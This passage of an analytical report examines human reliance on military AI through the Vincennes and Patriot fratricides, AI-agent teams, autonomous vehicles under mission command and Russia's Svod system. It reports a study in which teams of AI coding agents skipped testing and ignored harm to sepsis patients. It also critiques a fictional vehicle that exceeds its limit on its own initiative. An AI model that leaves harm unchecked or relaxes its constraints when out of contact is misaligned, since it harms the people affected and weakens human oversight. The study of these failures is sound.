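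Some users may ignore the software. *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices on the battlefield*, a study published by the Australian Army's research centre, put participants into realistic simulations involving lethal force and recorded what they did. Its findings suggest that people do not always give the system's data any weight, so an army could pay for advice that has no effect on decisions.

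Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, draws on earlier research to argue that automation bias increases under the pressure and stress typical of war. The Israeli result seems to contradict this, but high stakes can affect an officer differently from lack of time. An officer who fears killing civilians may examine a recommendation more closely, while one with ten seconds to decide has no time to examine it. The same officer could therefore be averse to the software and dependent on it at different times on the same day.

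Evidence from military operations is thin and disputed. Early press reports on Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected combatants, described operators approving targets within seconds. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting, think those accounts were probably wrong and that the results reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders made the important error before operators reviewed any targets, and researchers would not find it by testing operators.

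### What the crew of USS Vincennes believed

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system, which joins radar, computers and displays, correctly identified a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected its output.

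In comments included in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), Adm. William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Aegis accurately recorded the airliner's position, altitude, speed and transponder codes. The data showed an aircraft climbing steadily and replying only with a type of code that both civilian and military aircraft use.

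The mistake began when the officer responsible for identification queried the aircraft's transponder. His device received replies from only one area at a time, and he had to move that area by hand. He left it for almost 90 seconds near Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airfield from which the airliner had taken off. The code he received, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there. He announced a possible F-14, and another operator attached that label to the contact on the large shared display.

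The crew then lost track of the aircraft's height. As it came within about 15 nautical miles, the petty officer who coordinated tactical information began reporting that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed on the spoken reports without looking at his console, which showed the same figures. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the men who made the reports. One officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

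Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Throughout, his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its guns had jammed, and it was turning so sharply that equipment fell in the control room. The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides had noted the airliner's altitude as 11,000 feet, judged it no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. The Sides was not in the gun battle, and the aircraft was not heading for it.

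Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation. Once the petty officer was sure he was watching an F-14 on an attack run, his mind may have rejected figures that did not fit. In terms of situation awareness, the crew misunderstood what the contact was, stopped perceiving its altitude correctly and so anticipated an attack that was not coming. Within the same seven minutes, the crew believed a stray reading from one device and overlooked accurate readings from another, so neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion describes the error well.

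The senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. Gen. George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have determined the captain's decision, since the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its true height. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's data system alone.

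The equipment's layout made the errors easier to make. The large display could not show altitude, so an officer had to look down at a separate readout and find the number among others. Fogarty recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large display and a way to make the transponder device follow the selected aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that, when the findings came out, the Pentagon also promised psychological testing for Aegis operators.

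The US military was investigating itself, and Iran supplied neither wreckage nor a flight recorder, so the investigation's judgements about blame deserve some suspicion. Its account of the altitude is more reliable, because it rests on the ship's data tapes and agrees with testimony from the Sides. The crew's memories were much less accurate. Several recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet before or at the moment of firing, but the airliner fell through that height 33 seconds after the first missile struck. False information also passed up the command chain. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounted that Crowe first told the public the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour.

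### Observing the effects in a real user

Anyone evaluating a new system should record what users do rather than rely on what they remember, and should log the most senior users in the same way as everyone else. The Vincennes tapes preserved the actions of many console operators, but investigators could not recover what the captain and his air defence adviser had done at their own consoles.

To observe automation bias, a trainer can insert wrong recommendations into an exercise while keeping correct evidence available to the user. The user gives a first judgement, sees the advice and gives a final judgement. Among the cases where the first judgement and the advice conflict, the trainer counts how often the user abandons a correct judgement for bad advice. In a separate trial, the trainer should leave a real target unmarked and record whether the user finds it. Wrong recommendations should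 be rare, since a user who sees one every few minutes will check far more than usual.

Nobody can plant errors in live operations to test officers, but logs can show whether an officer opened the source image before approving a strike and how long the officer looked at it. A run of approvals faster than anyone could read the evidence is a better warning sign than a high approval rate alone, because the software may have been right.

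A test for aversion to AI advice must give users correct advice that contradicts their first answer, a case the West Point figures did not isolate. Giving some users the same advice under a human analyst's name shows whether they object to the content or to its source. Once the system is in use, a reviewer can check how many rejected recommendations were right. Users who have stopped opening the software leave no rejections to review, so the reviewer should also look at who logs in.

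A common way to measure situation awareness is to freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions. An air defence operator might have to say where the nearest unidentified aircraft is, whether it is climbing and where it will be in two minutes. These questions test perception, understanding and anticipation in turn. The trainer can then switch off the automation and time how long the operator takes to regain control. An operator who rarely does the work by hand may lose the skill over a career, so a good result soon after training may not last.

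Workload is usually measured with a questionnaire, most often NASA's Task Load Index, in which users rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure and effort. A second task, such as answering radio calls, provides a check that does not depend on self-report, because people reply more slowly when the main task takes all their attention. Observers should take both measures during quiet periods and during a failure, since an average over a shift hides the peak. They should interpret a low score alongside the answers to the situation awareness questions. A low score shows that the software has helped if the operator can also say what every contact is doing, but an operator who cannot has probably stopped watching. The written requirements should set the threshold for each score.

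## Effects on crews and staff teams

Operators who score well individually can still perform poorly as a crew. The Vincennes crew passed a false altitude from person to person, a fault that testing each operator alone would not reveal.

### What team members do for each other

Members of a team keep a shared picture of events, check each other's work, notice when someone is overloaded and move work to whoever has time. An AI system changes all four activities, partly through the work it does and partly by removing the need for some conversations.

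Shared situation awareness means that team members have the same understanding of whatever their jobs have in common. A gunner doesn't need to know the reasons for attacking a bridge, for example, but the gunner, the drone pilot and the airspace officer must agree on where a helicopter is.

Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe two routines that armies use to build this understanding. In a confirmation briefing, subordinate commanders restate the mission and the higher commander's intent. In a back briefing, they explain how they will carry it out, including routes, timings, risks and coordination with their neighbours. Officers who have misunderstood an order tend to reveal it while explaining. If a language model drafts the briefing from the same order, however, the wording will match the commander's even if the officer has misunderstood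 the order.

Much other checking happens in unplanned conversations. Suppose a fires planner phones an intelligence officer for the position of an enemy gun. The officer reads out the coordinates and mentions that the report is six hours old, so the planner asks for a newer one. Once software puts the position on the planner's screen, the planner no longer needs to call. The screen may also show the report's age, but the planner has to think to look for it. In Ares & Athena's *Machine Learning*, the British Army's research centre asked what happens in a headquarters when people deal less with each other and more with machines. The publication was meant to give officers something to think about, and it left the question open.

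People also notice overload in each other. A tired colleague answers late, repeats questions or goes quiet. Software may give no such sign when it is working on data that it handles badly, and it cannot detect that a radio operator is struggling unless a designer has given it a way to measure workload. Work is also harder to hand back to people than to hand to software. If software is handling a surge of reports that would swamp five analysts, those analysts cannot take over when it stops.

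### False agreement

Cross-checking works best when people use separate evidence. Suppose two analysts each wrongly call a vehicle hostile once in 20 cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same vehicle once in 400 cases. If both read the label from the same software, which is wrong once in 20 cases, they will both be wrong once in 20 cases. The second analyst then adds no information, but the commander feels surer because two officers agree.

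Sometimes a person outside the usual process spots the error. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that the carrier strike group's first sign of serious trouble came when its lawyer, whose job does not include identifying aircraft, happened to notice friendly symbols on a track that others had taken for an anti-ship missile. Then a call came over a voice circuit: "Stop shooting at us."

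### How Patriot crews came to trust the machine

False agreement also contributed to one of two mistaken shootings by US Army Patriot batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The two shootings killed three allied airmen in total.

Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. A battery's crew works in a van, the Engagement Control Station, connected to a radar and several launchers. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries from its own control post, where a tactical director gives the orders. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

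In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with Patriot, much of it as an Army engineering psychologist. He traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in more crowded airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode.

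In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for Patriot crews to control each step of an engagement, so they relied on the system's automatic mode. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was pleased with Patriot and kept relying on the automatic mode after the war. It also reduced the crews' training and experience. Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper. He says a warrant officer who investigated the 2003 shootings later told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

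A system set up to meet heavy missile attacks was poorly suited to the 2003 war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, compared with some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. It judged the missile defence a substantial success, with eight confirmed interceptions and one probable. But with about 60 batteries operating, there were millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur.

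### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The equipment queried the aircraft's identification transponder and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

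The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry, which found that several safeguards had failed. Ground crew had tested the transponder before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. Yet there was no firm evidence that the transponder responded to any interrogation during the mission. The inquiry considered a power failure the most likely cause, and the cockpit displays might not have shown it. There was a procedure for returning without a working transponder, but a crew who believed theirs was working would not have known to use it.

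Nobody on the ground had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query that all coalition aircraft used. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world, though they could have been limited to those Iraq was known to have. A descending Tornado met these criteria. The planners who wrote the return routes had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

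The crew were also cut off from people who might have recognised the aircraft. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew worked largely apart from headquarters. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Patriot units. The inquiry thought a wider picture would have made the crew more likely to identify the Tornado as friendly.

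It is less clear whether the crew had time to ask anyone. The Ministry of Defence says they had about a minute to decide, and that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds. The figures may cover different parts of the same event. A minute is enough to call the next battery if somebody has practised the call, but with only ten seconds, the only useful checks are those made before the aircraft appears.

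US Central Command found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the loss, though other systems might have prevented it. This overstates automation's role, because the RAF inquiry concluded that a single encrypted reply from the Tornado would have prevented both the wrong classification and the shot.

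### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before the system fired again. They left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. According to Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported an incoming missile to the battalion's control post, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front also reported a missile and decided that it was being targeted. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

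Hawley says electromagnetic interference with the radar caused the track and there was no missile. If he is right, neither radar could reliably confirm the other's track, because both were the same type and ran the same software. The tactical director then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Since the batteries were still in automatic mode, the order had the effect of a command to fire. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the expected target, found no missile there and homed in on one of the jets, killing the pilot, Lt. Nathan White.

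According to the Post, Central Command's summary said the control post ordered the launch of two missiles and did not mention any misunderstanding. The accounts are consistent if the investigators treated the order to make the launchers ready as an order to fire. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, but the summary did not explain how. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, and Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

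The standby arrangement was a sensible attempt to restore human approval, but it depended on everyone remembering how two separate settings worked together, and on orders having the effect on the equipment that the director expected.

### Why the crews did not question it

Hawley reports that the Army's inquiry criticised Patriot training for "rote drills" and considered the weapon too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Units tended to put inexperienced people in the most important posts, both in the battery's van and in the battalion's control post.

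Tests before the war had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but training and operating procedures did not cover this. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but nobody tested whether they could. Crews therefore learned to trust Patriot from their instructors and commanders, and a lone sceptic in the van would have been going against the unit's training. This problem differs from one operator's automation bias, and an army cannot solve it by selecting more careful operators.

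Hawley also resists blaming the crews, because engineers, trainers and commanders had made the important decisions years earlier. *Machine Failing* (2024), which uses the Patriot shootings and the Vincennes as case studies, likewise stresses flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software.

### What the Army changed

Command arrangements changed fastest. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own controllers to authorise each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so the rule effectively made Patriot unusable. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested against an attack. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

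The Army was slower to reform the crew itself. It had accepted that two people in a van could no longer run engagements alone, and it tried adding a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion command post. This larger team, modelled on the control room of an Aegis cruiser, would take over the decision to fire if it could build a better picture of the situation quickly enough. When the Army tested the idea with new software in 2006, mistaken shootings of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The test crews were also inadequately trained, which made it hard to judge whether the centre helped.

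Instructors improved the training by adding incidents like those of 2003 and teaching crews how to query the system's classifications. By 2017, however, the Army had not lengthened the training substantially, and operators still moved on before they became fully proficient. Similar errors continued to appear in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. The British commander who reviewed the RAF inquiry recommended checking every aircraft's transponder after take-off and modifying the Tornado so that the cockpit warning would appear for every kind of failure.

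### Research on mixed teams

Hawley advises crews to build trust gradually, learning from experience when the system is right and when it needs a closer look. Researchers who work on human-AI teams study how a whole group might do this. The US National Academies' 2022 report on human-AI teaming is a common starting point. Its committee found it useful to think of people and AI as a team, but wanted people to remain in charge, and called for more research on shared situation awareness and trust. The report predates ChatGPT, so it does not cover staffs who plan by talking to a language model.

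Two years later, Hagos, El Alami and Rawat reviewed the literature in *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (2024) and still listed trust and the difficulty of explaining AI output as significant challenges. They expect AI to improve a team's awareness, but they have not trialled the framework they propose.

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to trace how one bad exchange between a person and a machine affects later decisions. In its hypothetical example, software recommends a new landing order that an air traffic controller cannot understand in time. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start ignoring the software or accepting its recommendations without understanding them. In a team, if one controller ignores the software and a colleague follows it,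 they may be working from different landing orders without knowing it.

These works contain more argument than measurement, so a headquarters has to collect its own evidence. A trainer can extend the freeze test for situation awareness to a whole team by comparing members' separate answers with each other as well as with the actual situation. Disagreement shows that the team lacks a common picture, but it also gives members a reason to talk. A confident, unanimous wrong answer is worse because nobody has a reason to question it.

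### When AI agents work in teams

Some staffs will soon supervise groups of AI agents, which are systems that each pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and memory. Such groups can suffer from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else to deal with. Psychologists described this in human bystanders in the 1960s. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) found it among AI agents working without people.

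In one task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in the scenario if missed. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. The researchers chose goals that conflict, so the agents had to decide which goal to prioritise. Catching enough cases means treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each, and discharging the other 73 costs $500 each, so the average is at least $1,445.

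In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that could not contact each other. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a model alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

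Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, less likely to discover the harm, and less likely to try to fix it when they did. They tended to stay within their assigned part of the work. The researchers then tried different arrangements. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team, and how much of that gain remained after adjusting statistically for testing, discovery and attempted fixes. If the gain drops a lot after the adjustment, that suggests the arrangement worked by getting agents to check.

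| Arrangement | Gain over ordinary team | Gain left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change anyone's work. The document was the manager's written statement of what a safe system must do, and it seems to have made agents more cautious without making them check more. Using both was the most reliable. The gain from group chat was not statistically significant. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety, much like what many organisations tell their human staff,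 did not reliably help either.

These findings call for caution, partly because all the agents were versions of Anthropic's Claude. Another Claude model judged from the transcripts whether the agents had checked their work. It had access to each run's outcome, but had to support its judgements with quotations. In the news task, checking consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The agents may also have kept to their own parts because their training rewards following instructions, whereas a junior officer may keep quiet out of deference or lack of time.

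The result is best treated as a warning about a likely weak point in mixed staffs. If one officer supervises the agent that plans movement, another the agent that plans artillery fire and a third the agent that manages airspace, each can approve sound work while nobody checks whether the pieces fit together. A headquarters can guard against this by naming one officer to check the assembled plan, with the authority to stop it or have any part redone. That officer also needs a source of information that does not come from the agents. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case could have stopped the engagement but was looking at the same false track as everyone else.

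## Command of field units that include autonomous systems

A platoon leader commands about 30 soldiers in contact with the enemy, without a staff and with less time than a staff officer, who can usually hold back a faulty plan while someone fixes it. If the platoon receives two supply robots, a reconnaissance drone and an armed ground vehicle, its leader also has to give them orders, supervise them, keep them running and decide beforehand what each will do when the radio fails.

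### Orders become limits

A corporal ordered to watch a bridge knows without being told to leave when the platoon leaves, and not to shoot at refugees crossing it. Somebody has to state such things to a machine or build them into it. The order therefore sets limits on time, space and permitted action. It might allow a supply vehicle to choose its own route between the river and the main road until 18:00, but require it to stay out of the village. For an armed vehicle, the order must also specify what it may shoot at and whether a person has to approve each shot.

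The limits affect each other. A vehicle moving at 20 km/h that is allowed to continue for five minutes without contact can travel nearly 1.7 km in that time, so even this short limit could let it enter a neighbouring platoon's area.

A unit that uses these machines also needs specialists, either in the unit or elsewhere, to charge batteries, load maps, replace broken tracks and allocate radio frequencies. Russian drone units competed for frequencies and jammed one another so often that developers added a frequency-booking function to Groza, a Russian fire-control program, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. The platoon has to protect any technician who travels with it. If the technician stays in the rear, they can change the software overnight without the platoon leader knowing, unless someone is responsible for reporting each update.

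### How many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out is the maximum number of machines one person can control at once. Robotics researchers estimate it from neglect time, which is how long a machine works acceptably unattended, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to check the machine and give it new instructions.

Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

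If a supply vehicle runs alone for two minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can supervise at most five (150 ÷ 30). On broken ground or under fire, the same vehicle may need help after 30 seconds, and the limit falls to two. An army that bases the number of vehicles per supervisor on a quiet trial will give each supervisor three more than they can handle in battle. Distrust also lowers the limit, because a supervisor who doubts a machine checks it for longer.

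The formula also assumes that the machines need help one at a time and that the supervisor has nothing else to do. But jamming can cut every link at once, and a platoon leader also has soldiers to command. Assigning the machines to a dedicated operator may be better, though the platoon then has one fewer rifleman.

Current practice in Ukraine is often closer to several people per machine. In the Russian drone teams that CSIS describes, one soldier flies the drone and marks the target, while a second holds a tablet running Groza, a program that calculates the firing data. A fire direction officer then sends the data to the guns. Although this process still uses a crew, reports suggest that it has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes.

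### Which principles of mission command a machine can meet

In a 2020 paper for the Association of the United States Army, Robert Bunker rated the principles of mission command as they apply to armed robots. Hepworth and colleagues revised his ratings after working through a fictional casualty evacuation.

| Principle | Bunker's rating | Revised rating by Hepworth and colleagues | What happens in the fictional evacuation |
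|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | The commander has confidence in the vehicle, which cannot trust anyone |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" | The vehicle repeats back its route and constraints |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | It weighs the casualty's life against concealment and delay |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | It works out how to carry out a spoken order |
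| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within functional bounds | It takes a detour that nobody has approved |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | It estimates the risks of three routes |

In the story, a soldier lies unconscious and needs surgery, but enemy air defences keep helicopters away. The commander turns to an uncrewed ground vehicle, which proposes a fast route over open ground, a partly covered route and a slow, well-hidden route. The commander picks the partly covered route and tells the vehicle to prioritise concealment over speed. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. If a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time, it must notify the commander and include a recommendation.

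Dust on the track makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down, which adds 2 to 3% and is within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but it does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when the news arrives partway through. The casualty reaches the hospital alive.

Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, and a sensible corporal would have done the same, but it was an easy case. On a 40-minute journey, the 5% limit is two minutes and the 7% detour is two minutes 48 seconds, so the vehicle exceeded its limit by 48 seconds to save a life. The order also did not specify whether "notify" meant "wait for an answer", or whether the 5% applied to each deviation or to the whole journey, as a real order would have to.

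The vehicle resolved the first gap by relaxing a constraint on journey time because it had lost contact. That was tolerable, but it would have been dangerous to relax the boundary of an area where it must not fire for the same reason.

The revised ratings are weak evidence about real machines because Hepworth and colleagues invented both the vehicle and the abilities that earned it those ratings. They accept that shared understanding between people and machines is an unsolved research problem. Researchers mostly measure it by giving questionnaires to the people, and they have no agreed way to measure it in the machine. A leader can learn more by asking a hard question, such as "What will you do if the track is blocked and I don't answer?", than by having the order repeated back.

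The "yes" for risk acceptance is the most doubtful rating, although it appears in both assessments. The vehicle calculates risks, but the commander accepts them by choosing a route and will have to answer for that choice. The casualty bears the risk but is unconscious and cannot take part in the decision.

Soldiers may also credit a machine with qualities it lacks. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its training. The soldiers could easily decide that it has bonded with the sergeant and start treating it like a military working dog. Someone might then take a foolish risk to rescue it, or they might not report the fault.

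### Human command or human control

Demands for "meaningful human control" arose from fear that weapons would roam wide areas unsupervised for long periods. States discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations now refer to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Hepworth and colleagues would replace control with "meaningful human command", the idea behind their evacuation story.

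Critics of constant supervision object that it is slow and easy to jam, and add that armies already assign responsibility through command. A colonel does not approve each shot a company fires but still answers for how the company fights. In an earlier version of the idea, Kate Devitt proposed that commanders record in advance what a weapon may do in foreseeable situations, as patients record which medical treatments they would accept.

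The objection is that this loosens supervision of particular uses of force. An intent given at noon can cover a strike at three o'clock on a target that no person has looked at. Whether the strike is lawful depends on who is there at three. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the states bound by it to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, and nobody can do that remotely once the communications link is lost. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, published by the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, warns more broadly that the pursuit of speed risks "decoupling the chain of command from the chain of accountability".

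Hepworth and colleagues argue that a chain of responsibility always exists because people design, test, certify and deploy every autonomous system. They would build legal, ethical and doctrinal constraints into the machine, train commanders with it, and keep its decisions open to inspection. Accountability would rest on the controls of the whole unit rather than on one operator's ability to press a stop button.

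This approach is better at establishing who is accountable after a wrong strike than who should prevent one. Its proponents say it does not try to predict each of the machine's actions, which may be impossible. A commander who can't predict what a machine will do within its limits has to accept anything those limits allow, so preventing a wrong strike depends entirely on the limits.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest, because Hepworth and colleagues accept that control does not require steering the machine by hand. They still disagree about how long a commander's judgement remains valid. A leader who has watched an enemy trench for an hour can reasonably authorise an attack on it in the next two minutes. That authorisation would hardly justify an attack the next morning, when the trench may hold prisoners or wounded. A broad intent is usually enough for evacuation and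 supply. For attacks on people, the leader should either approve the target or set limits short and narrow enough that the original judgement still holds when the weapon fires.

### Russia's Svod

Mission command assumes that junior leaders are allowed to make decisions. CSIS's *Russia’s Cap on Partner Aid* describes a Russian military that treats delegation and initiative as threats and has a centralised command culture because its levels do not trust each other. Rapid wartime expansion has also left the army short of experienced junior officers. Russia intends Svod to compensate for these weaknesses, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called “Svod”* (2026), a Ukrainian report of an analysis in Forbes.

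Russia's Svod system puts information from drones, satellites and intelligence reports on a shared digital map. *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration*, from NATO's centre of expertise on command and control (C2COE), found that Svod's automation mainly filters data and ranks targets, and makes few advanced decisions of its own.

An earlier system for the same level of command had failed. Russia used it in exercises in 2016 and moved it into production by 2018, but CSIS cites reports of unreliable data links, patchy integration and poor resistance to jamming. The Russian commentator Alexei Leonkov, writing in the government newspaper, blamed its complexity (Российская газета's *Эксперт Леонков* (2026)). The system required the army to re-equip everything from armoured vehicles to radios and never became a working tool for the infantry. Meanwhile, soldiers improvised with a hiking app and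 Discord, a chat service for gamers. Spyware in a doctored copy of the app exposed their positions, and a Russian ban on Discord in 2024 disrupted the networks they had built there.

Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy defence minister responsible for digital technology, told the newspaper Kommersant that by September 2026 all six Russian force groupings were using the new Svod system "to one extent or another" (Сотак (2026), in *ИИ уже стал фактором военного превосходства*). That could mean a handful of headquarters in each. Units on the same part of the front can pass targets directly to each other. Support centres answer users by secure phone, messaging apps and chatbots, and developers send corrections to everyone. The army still has to train more instructors and users.

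Shcherbinin insists that Svod does not automate the command of troops. *Система СВОД предоставляет информацию не только командирам* (2026), from the defence ministry's television channel Звезда, reported that the commander chooses how to strike when a target appears, and that any soldier with an authorised device can use the system. Yet the general commanding one grouping told the defence minister that Svod had made "automated" fire against the enemy possible (Российская газета, *Минобороны РФ*, 2026). These accounts could both be true if the software passes on targets and a person still orders the shot, but neither man has published enough detail to check this. The general also said that units using Svod had only good things to say about it, but this is weak evidence because he was reporting to a superior.

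Svod gives junior leaders more information, but nothing in these accounts shows that it gives them more authority. A lieutenant who sees a target on the screen gains little if the colonel still expects to be asked for permission. Software can even increase the colonel's control. Another Russian system links each drone pilot's video to a personal number, so instructors can follow individual performance and pilots find it harder to invent hits. That improves training and reporting, but it also lets superiors watch each pilot's work closely.

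Outside analysts doubt that technology will change the habit. RUSI's *Russia's Selective Adaptation* finds that Russian forces adapt their tactics and equipment quickly but their organisation very slowly. Ridl's *Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Army* argues that poorly trained officers and the army's decision-making already limit its command systems, and that AI may widen the gap.

Shcherbinin's main measure of success is the time from finding a target to hitting it. A fast strike scores equally well whether or not it hits the right target. To find out whether Svod has loosened central command, the army would have to count the decisions junior leaders now make without asking.

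A case involving older technology supports the doubters. Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021), in *From Tools to Teammates*, note that French tanks in 1940 were in many respects better than German ones. French officers planned a defensive war because they did not believe that short-service conscripts could carry out offensive operations. An army that distrusts its lieutenants may likewise use software to supervise them, even if the software could let them act more independently.

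### Ukraine and China

Ukraine has a comparable system, Delta, which combines a shared battlefield map with tools for controlling drones. According to CSIS, Russian military scholars estimated in early 2025 that their forces were one and a half to two years behind it. They may have wanted to alarm their superiors into spending more, but NATO C2COE also rates the Ukrainians as masters of this kind of command. Both armies inherited Soviet habits, and both have relied on volunteers and civilian engineers who write software faster than the state does, so tradition alone cannot explain Ukraine's lead. Delta's head start is also weak evidence of how much freedom a Ukrainian platoon leader has, which varies with the brigade and its commander.

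Chinese military writers expect "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI is part of reconnaissance, decision-making and weapons. The Chinese military press has also complained for about a decade of the "five incapables", meaning officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Mission command requires junior leaders to do much of this. As in Russia, software that recommends actions is an attractive remedy, but officers who cannot judge a situation are poorly equipped to evaluate the software's recommendations.

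In China's military, a commander shares responsibility with a political commissar, and a Communist Party committee makes major decisions collectively. An order to a machine would have to reflect an intent that several people had agreed on, and they may be hard to assemble when that intent needs to change.

In UN talks in 2018, China supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover only weapons nobody could stop once started. Hepworth and colleagues call the criteria implausible. China has not fought a large war since 1979, so its military writing reflects its officers' hopes and worries, while Russian and Ukrainian forces have had to make their methods work under jamming.

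### When the link drops

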